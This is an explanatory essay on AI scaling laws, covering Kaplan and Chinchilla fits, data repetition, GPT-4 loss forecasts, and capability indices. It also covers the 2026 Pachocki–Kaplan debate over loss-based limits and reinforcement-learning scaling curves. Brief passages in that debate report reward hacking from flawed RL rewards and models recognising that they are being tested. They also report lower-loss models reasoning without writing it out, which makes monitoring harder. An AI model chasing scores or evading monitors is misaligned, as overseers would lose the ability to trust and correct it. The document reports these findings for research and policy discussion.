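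*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters, combined with the small scale of its runs. OpenAI left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With OpenAI's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters outside the table and 26 million in it. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion outside the table and 0.2 billion in it. The larger model is 256 times the size of the smaller one by OpenAI's count but only 131 times by the full count. OpenAI's method therefore exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

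Forecasters have reason to be cautious about any fitted exponent. In this case, ordinary decisions about counting and tuning moved the exponent from 0.5 to 0.73, even though both teams' curves fitted their own data well.

### From two inputs to one

A forecast usually starts from compute alone, so the forecaster has to turn the two-input law into a law for compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections), which gives C ≈ 6ND. The rest takes four steps:

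1. Replace D with C/(6N). The loss above the floor becomes A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β. As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises.
2. Find the lowest point by setting the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β, so the best models keep the two terms in a fixed ratio.
3. Combine this with the budget C ≈ 6ND. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)).
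4. Put these back into the formula. Both terms now fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the original Chinchilla exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.339 × 0.285 / 0.624, or 0.155. Hence

L = 1.69 + K × C^(−0.155)

for some constant K. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 2^(−0.155), or 0.90, and so removes about 10% of it. Halving that part of the loss takes about 88 times the compute.

The exponent is three times OpenAI's 0.05, but it applies only to the loss above the floor. Each doubling of compute cuts that loss by 10%. At around 10^20 FLOP, it is a third of the total loss, so a doubling lowers the total by 3.4%, the same as in OpenAI's law. At Chinchilla's scale, it is only an eighth, so a doubling lowers the total by 1.2%.

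### The refit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the same formula to them. Their constants differed significantly from DeepMind's.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
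| Compute exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Share of loss above the floor removed per doubling | 10% | 12% |
| Best tokens per parameter, roughly | 70 | 20 |
| Loss at 10^26 FLOP with the best split | 1.79 | 1.88 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over runs when it should have summed them. The averages were so small that the search for the best fit stopped early, which also explains why the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. The paper then rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

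The refit resolved an inconsistency in DeepMind's results. The original formula had recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods recommended about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refit matters even more for long-range forecasts, because at 10^26 FLOP the original formula predicts a loss below the refit's floor. As is usual in such fits, the higher floor comes with larger exponents.

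The best way to split compute between model size and data is still quite uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit at 10^26 FLOP, and they cite evidence that better data lowers the best ratio. Li and colleagues found that published studies disagree about the best ratio.

### When one input stops growing

The figure of 10% or 12% per doubling holds only if the developer grows the model and the data together, uses fresh text throughout, keeps the same architecture, and tunes training well at every size.

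The refitted formula predicts how the loss changes if the model stops growing. The table starts from Chinchilla and gives the loss above the floor after further doublings of compute.

| Doublings of compute | Model and data both grow | Only the data grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.082 |

At first the difference is small enough that a developer could easily miss it. By the tenth doubling, extra data removes only 2% of the loss above the floor. No amount of data can bring that loss below 0.081, the part due to the model's size, so a fixed input in effect creates a higher floor.

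Enlarging a model while holding the data fixed can raise its loss on new examples, because the model may memorise the examples it was trained on. This is called overfitting, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for it. Bryant and Liu trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images. The lowest achievable loss fell as the networks grew to about 250,000 parameters and then rose, even though the researchers used the best point of each training run.

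### Repeated data

Growing model size and data in balance requires a great deal of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that compute is already outgrowing the supply of good text. Developers respond by training on the same text several times.

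An earlier formula treated each repeat as worth less than the one before, down to nothing. That allows for wasted compute but not for harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, making as many as 16 passes over the data, and found that repetition did harm the larger models. Their simplest law keeps the Chinchilla terms, counts every repeated token in D, and adds a penalty:

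penalty = P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. A bigger model or a smaller collection of text makes each repeat more harmful. In the most accurate version of the formula, the harm also grows faster than the number of repeats.

They then trained the models that each law recommended. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens.

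| Compute, in FLOP | Law followed | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 1 × 10^19 | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who followed the Chinchilla law would have doubled the compute and ended up with a worse model. With the better recipe, doubling the compute reduced the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by only 1.4%. These models are small, and the point at which repetition starts to hurt will differ for large ones.

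The penalty also depends on the training method. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, discourages memorisation, and raising it to ten times the standard setting cut the penalty by about 70%. A shortage of data therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on compute, but forecasters can't carry over an exponent measured on fresh text.

### Overtrained models

Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss only for a given training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer what researchers call an overtrained model, which is smaller and trained on far more text, because it costs less to use.

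Overtraining has a cost when someone later trains the model further. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in which they trained a model on D₁ tokens and then continued on D₂ tokens. In some runs the second stage used computer code or mathematics, and in others they enlarged the model first. The final loss followed

L = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁)

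More training in the first stage gives the second a lower starting loss but a smaller exponent. Suppose α₂ is 0.2 and α₃ is 0.005. Each doubling of D₂ then removes 5.7% of the loss above the floor after 10 billion tokens of first-stage training, but only 4.2% after a trillion.

Training from scratch can therefore be better when there is enough second-stage data. Liew and Kato expanded a model from half a billion parameters to a billion and kept training it. The expanded model was ahead at first, but a billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The formula also predicts that a model expanded from a heavily trained base will eventually fall behind one expanded from a lightly trained base, but the measured differences were too small and noisy to confirm this.

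### Predicting GPT-4

When the conditions hold, the forecasts can be very accurate. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from smaller models trained by the same methods. None of them used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a gap of more than 13 doublings. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L = a × C^b + c, and made the forecast soon after the main run began, without using any results from that run. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

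OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. Because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate across problems and reversed the sign. The result fell towards zero as a power of compute.

Suppose the negative natural log of the typical pass rate starts at 2 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The pass rate then starts at 14%, or e^(−2), rises to 37%, 61% and 78% over the next three tenfold increases, and approaches 100% without exceeding it.

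OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Willison (2023) quotes the researcher Sam Bowman, who called such precision unusual in the history of software and a powerful tool for attracting investment, because a team can propose a very expensive training run with reasonable confidence in the result.

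This is strong evidence that one exponent can hold over a wide range. But it comes from a single developer using a fixed method, so it gives little reason to trust a curve fitted across different companies' models.

### Why a power law appears

No theory yet explains all of these results. Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* notes that earlier theories often predicted that loss would fall with data at an exponent of 1 or 1/2. The measured exponents are much smaller: 0.095 when the fit has no loss floor, and roughly 0.3 to 0.4 when it has one. Three newer ideas give small exponents, but they differ on where the power law should end.

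One explanation of the power law treats a model as dividing the space of possible inputs into N cells and learning one answer for each. If inputs vary along d independent features, the width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). Doubling N halves the width when there is one feature, but reduces it by only 3.4% when there are 20. Kaplan and colleagues mention that the exponent can be roughly interpreted as the inverse of the number of relevant features. On this view, loss falls slowly because language varies in so many ways, and the power law continues until only the unpredictable part of the text is left.

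Another idea is that the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. Liew and Kato draw on a theory by Marcus Hutter in which a model learns each fact the first time it appears in training. Suppose the r-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to r^(−(1+α)). After D examples, most facts with a frequency above 1/D have appeared, which are those up to a rank of about D^(1/(1+α)). The model's errors come from the rarer facts, whose combined frequency falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), or roughly D^(−α) when α is small. The power law in the loss would end if the supply of new facts ran out, and a different mix of data could change the exponent.

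In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu explains the exponent for model size through the model's width and depth. A language model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This contributes a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers mostly reduce error by averaging, which contributes a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters grows as width² × depth, so doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameters by 8 and halves both losses. This gives an exponent of 1/3, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 in the two Chinchilla fits. The explanation implies that the width term would stop following the power law once a model was wide enough to represent its features without overlap. It also suggests that a new architecture could change the exponent.

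### Are the returns poor?

In an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord interprets OpenAI's exponents pessimistically. The compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy (one divided by the loss), whereas the resources needed by practical methods in computer science rarely grow faster than the third power of a problem's size. Ord argues that better algorithms divide the compute needed by a constant but don't change the exponent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a second halving of the error would multiply the compute needed by another million, and that by the third it would probably be "game over".

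The arithmetic is right for OpenAI's law, but the compute needed to halve the error depends heavily on whether "error" means the whole loss or only the part above the floor. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, halving the part above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. No amount of compute can halve the whole loss from Chinchilla's level, because half of it is below the floor. Ord says that the Chinchilla results make the picture worse, which is true of the whole loss.

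The part of the loss above the floor seems the better measure of what a model has left to learn, because nobody can predict the rest. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that even a small reduction in this part might greatly improve quality. The exponent does not measure how much a lower loss is worth.

Another reply is that returns do diminish, but that this is not news. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that "diminishing returns" should mean falling short of the known power laws. In a November 2024 comment on Econlib, Gwern added that returns to AI had diminished from the beginning, and that developers had used the curves describing these diminishing returns to design their models.

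This definition is more useful for forecasting because it makes reports of a slowdown testable. Under the refit, quadrupling compute should remove 22% of the loss above the floor. A reduction of that size is the usual diminishing returns, while a reduction of only 10% would be worse than the curve predicts. With four times Chinchilla's compute, those reductions would give total losses of 1.94 and 1.96, so telling them apart requires measuring loss to well within 1%. Outsiders can rarely do so because they seldom have comparable losses for two models trained by the same methods.

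## From lower training loss to greater capability

Few people care about training loss for its own sake. To predict what a model will be able to do, a forecaster needs a second function, which turns loss into a score on some task. A common choice is an S-curve:

score = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here g is the score a model would get by guessing, c is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. The forecaster predicts the loss L from compute, then puts it into this formula.

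Suppose each question on a test has four options, so that g is 25%, and let c = 100%, L₀ = 1.90 and k = 50. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.98 and would score 27%. Five doublings of compute lower the loss to 1.90 and raise the score to nearly 60%. Five more doublings raise the score to nearly 90%, and the next ten add less than 10 percentage points. A forecaster with results only from much smaller models would see no progress, because they would all score about 25%.

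Loss is still a useful intermediate step in forecasting capability, because it accounts for many differences between models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with equal loss got about equal scores, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. But the paper also shows that the link between loss and scores is much less reliable than the link between compute and loss.

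### How a smooth loss can give a sudden jump

Some jumps in measured capability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a task only if all 20 tokens of its answer are right, and each token has the same independent chance of being right. If the loss per token is L, that chance is e^(−L), and the chance of getting all 20 right is e^(−20L).

| Loss per answer token | One-token answers right | 20-token answers right |
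|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss L halves at every step, but the first two models would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 long answers. The negative logarithm of the long-answer score is 20L, so it also halves at every step. OpenAI used the same transformation to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems.

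This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models showed no trend or scored close to chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that a different measure of success could make such jumps disappear. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work found that this is true of some tasks, while others stay "stubbornly emergent" whatever the measure. Four-digit addition may belong to the second group, since Caballero and colleagues could not predict its jump using only data from before the jump.

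An ability can also appear without visibly changing the loss, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 10% to giving them 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0002. The loss on other tokens may fall a good deal for reasons unrelated to the skill.

Two models with equal loss can differ in what they can do, because loss is an average over tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has about the same loss as one that gives half of them 90% and the other half 28%. If a task depends mainly on the tokens given 90%, the second model will do much better at it.

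Test scores can fall as the loss improves, which researchers call inverse scaling. For example, a test might ask for a well-known proverb with a different last word. A model that predicts ordinary text better is more likely to supply the usual ending, which is the wrong answer.

### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues measured how common these irregular patterns are, using results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 for 46 tasks, most of them familiar tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. For each task, they checked whether the scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

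Of the 46 tasks, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. Scores on the other 28 fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. A sudden jump may still follow an S-curve, but a forecaster with results from only the smaller models would have had no good way to extrapolate it.

The relationship between loss and test scores also depended on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. Lourie and colleagues compared these models using the same scores but measuring loss on different texts. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday description continues. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to get much better scores for a given loss. On CoQA,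 a test of answering questions about a passage, changing the text reversed which group looked better.

They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues, using 200 checkpoints (saved copies of models during training) with 20 million to a billion parameters. Three of the ten tasks gave a different trend:

- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The two projects had given the models different numbers of answer choices.
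- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible in the first project but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss.
- On the exam questions of MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of noise.

These research models were far smaller than commercial ones, and small models often score close to chance, so the predictable share might be higher among large models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement methods could make the link more reliable, much as better methods made neural networks easier to train.

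One such method uses the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its scores so far and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 individual tokens. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for S-curves fitted to the average loss. The comparison isn't quite even, because the S-curves were given the true future loss, while the network was given the scores from the first fifth of each training run.

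A more informative comparison is between two simpler versions of the network, one given only the earlier scores and the other given the average loss as well. The version without the loss was more accurate on eight of the ten main tests. For a model partway through training, earlier scores on a task seem to predict its later performance better than its average loss does.

### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

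In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of its models' loss since GPT-3.5 and linked certain loss levels to new abilities. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki reports the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability that a model with loss L assigned to the correct next token.

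| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | a 2026 model | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | none yet | unknown |

This probability rose by only ten percentage points between an early chatbot and a system that solves open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so the first three rows are a record of what happened, not a test of a forecast. The last row is a forecast, but it is vague because Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in that range without knowing what they will be.

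Pachocki also concedes that the floor is unknown, and that smaller reductions in loss should bring larger gains in ability as models approach it. If the floor is 0.30, the next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, removes 15% of the loss above it. If the floor is 0.60, the same step removes 44%. With the compute exponent from the refitted Chinchilla law, used here only for illustration, the step would take about 2.5 times the effective compute in the first case and 25 times in the second.

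The loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

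In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
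|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These differences come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that raises scores without lowering this loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5 at the same loss of 0.279.

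Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). This fits the only pair of models in the table trained without heavy reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher.

Anthropic's recent models fit Pachocki's case better. The table lists seven of them from highest to lowest loss. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so these numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's.

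| Anthropic model, 2026 | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Only the August internal model is out of order. A straight line fits every score to within 3 points, with an R² of 0.90, and rises about 5.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Part of this fit may be a coincidence of timing, since almost everything about these models improved between June and November. Still, loss seems to be a decent guide to a developer's next model as long as the later training changes only gradually. It failed badly for OpenAI in 2024 because the later training changed abruptly.

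The gain in index score that comes with a given drop in loss can also change. 机器之心 reports that METR observed faster improvement in OpenAI's loss in 2026, without nearly as much of a speedup in its scores on the public index.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a policy. Under this policy, AI developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

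One argument for using loss is that it may measure progress that existing tests don't capture. GPT-2 would score near zero on most modern benchmarks, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-3's day, but loss puts all three models on one scale. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Loss doesn't depend on whether people or AI systems designed the model, so it would still work as a measure if AI took over most of the research.

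Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. One is that, given the scores above, a limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product, by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or by training the model towards a slightly different objective. But to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

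Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of one can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning together, the rating for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. This is weak evidence because there are only four models and the largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may explain its lower rating.

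OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts the finding but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

The two positions overlap, because Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone. But a capability index covers only abilities that someone has already written a test for.

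Both measures probably track ability better than raw compute does. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for stricter rules. According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train.

### Ceilings, and why researchers build indices

A single benchmark can measure progress only between the score from guessing and its ceiling. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%, and the practical ceiling is about 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

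Near a ceiling, the raw score makes progress look slower than it is. GPT-4.1 scored less than 4 points higher than GPT-4, but it was only 2.8 points below the practical ceiling, compared with 6.6 for GPT-4, so it made less than half as many avoidable errors.

A capability index deals with this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI assumes that a model of capability M, on a benchmark of difficulty d, gets the score

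score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (M − d)))

where α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply its scores separate models of similar ability. A computer then searches for the values of M, d and α that best fit all the results at once. As one benchmark reaches its ceiling, harder ones take over, and the index keeps rising.

### How the scale changes the exponent

The choice between an index and a time horizon determines what exponent a forecaster gets. Suppose an index I rises by m points with each doubling of compute C, and a second measure H doubles with every s points of the index. In symbols,

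I = p + m × log₂C

H = q × 2^(I/s)

where p and q are constants. Substituting the first into the second gives

H = q × 2^(p/s) × 2^((m/s) × log₂C) = (q × 2^(p/s)) × C^(m/s)

because 2^(log₂C) is simply C. The bracket is a constant, so H is a power of compute with exponent m/s. A logarithmic relation on one scale has become a power law on another, although nothing about the models has changed.

With the earlier figures of m = 2.5 and s = 5, the exponent for the time horizon is again 0.5. Suppose the value of a model's work rose as the square or cube of its horizon.

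| Output | Effect of doubling compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | + 2.5 points | none (logarithmic) |
| Time horizon | × 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Value, if it rises as the square | × 2 | 1 |
| Value, if it rises as the cube | × 2.83 | 1.5 |

The same models show diminishing returns in the second row, constant returns in the third and increasing returns in the fourth.

Some facts do not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a model needs 16 times the compute to match a rival, that figure is the same whether the gap is described as 10 index points or as a fourfold longer horizon. The order of the models also stays the same. So does a sharp bend in a trend, because a smooth change of scale can speed up or slow down a curve only gradually. These are the safest things to forecast when there is no agreed scale.

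### Whether capability has a unit

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no current scale measures AI capability in equal units. To say that AI is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis thinks that every current measure puts models in roughly the right order but doesn't reliably show how far apart they are.

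A test result is evidence of general capability only if it measures a specific skill and that skill represents capability in general. For example, a stopwatch measures running speed directly, but a footballer who runs twice as fast is not twice as good at football.

Lewis traces the size of the capability index's units to the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI chose. Under this formula, on a benchmark with α = 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Formulas with other shapes might fit the results just as well, though Lewis concedes that the choice matters little for the broad trend.

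The greater worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Epoch AI's method can distinguish better models from steeper benchmarks only if every benchmark's score curve has the same S-shape, differing only in position and steepness (discrimination). If that assumption fails, changes in the tests can look like changes in the models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models are good at.

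Lewis attributes the exponential growth of time horizons to the time people need for a task, which rises steeply as the task gets harder. A child might take a minute over a multiplication that an adult does in a second, and an untrained adult might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the suite that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, so steady progress through the tasks produces exponential growth in the horizon.

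The horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. METR's own engineers did some tasks about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to set the baseline times. If that ratio held for every task, using the engineers' times would divide every horizon by about ten and leave the exponent unchanged. If the ratio were larger for long tasks than for short ones, the exponent would change too.

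The best argument for these measures is that different ones seem to agree. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step.

Lewis replies that the two measures may share a flaw. METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends at about the point when models finish the short set. The index shifts from older benchmarks to newer and sharper ones at around the same time. These transitions could bend both trends even if the models were improving steadily.

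A fourth measure gave ambiguous results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. Lewis notes that WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with low discrimination and no join to another benchmark, so its trend would also be steady if the speed-up found elsewhere came from a measurement flaw.

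The timing at individual companies is more informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the index by developer in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's stayed the same until late 2025 and then steepened by a similar factor. If a stretched section of the scale caused the change, any company's trend should steepen when its models pass through that section. But Anthropic's models reached scores close to those of o1 in early 2025, well before their trend changed.

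This counts against the idea that a stretched scale explains the whole acceleration. Lewis's related point that newer benchmarks favour reasoning could still hold, because Anthropic may have scaled up reasoning training later, as nostalgebraist suspects. In that case the acceleration is real for the skills the benchmarks test, but its size for AI in general remains unknown.

The same caution applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, measured on the capability index. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, and so roughly twice as many doublings of the time horizon. The models' usefulness and danger did not necessarily grow twice as fast.

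A forecaster can still predict the time horizon on a named set of tasks, but applying the result to other work is harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on real internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations had implied.

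## Reinforcement learning and inference as separate inputs

Developers can raise a model's scores without lowering its loss by using compute after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI did this with o3. The compute can go to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct answer. It can also go to inference, or running the finished model, where a user can let the model reason for longer or attempt the same problem several times.

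Each of these inputs has its own curve, so a forecast based on total compute depends on how developers divide it.

### The S-curve for reinforcement learning

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training and fitted the S-curve used for test scores:

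S = S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^k)

Here S is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. As before, S₀ is the starting score, S₁ is the ceiling and C₀ is the midpoint of the climb. The steepness k determines how many doublings of C the climb takes.

The longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted an S-curve to only the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and estimated a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of about 10,900 hours and a steepness of 1.70. The rest of the run followed this curve closely. A power law fitted to the same results had a ceiling of 100%. When the researchers dropped the results before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

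This was a fairly easy test, however, because the run was already near its ceiling at 50,000 hours. The fitted constants imply these shares of the possible gain:

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Predicting from the steep middle is much harder. From the midpoint, the next three doublings add 26%, 15% and 6% of the possible gain. On a logarithmic axis the curve is almost straight around the midpoint, and extending that line would predict a score above the ceiling within two doublings. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, faced this problem when they trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, so they did not try to estimate a ceiling and instead fitted a straight line,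 in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the score.

Near the ceiling, a forecast for the same run is fairly safe, but a change of method can raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one setup by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. In another, increasing the maximum answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5% but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. According to the fitted curves, the model with short answers had made 90% of its possible gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, while the one with long answers had made only a third. A developer who compared them early could easily have chosen the method with the lower ceiling.

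The S-curve also requires stable training. The team's version of a recipe from the Chinese company DeepSeek became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

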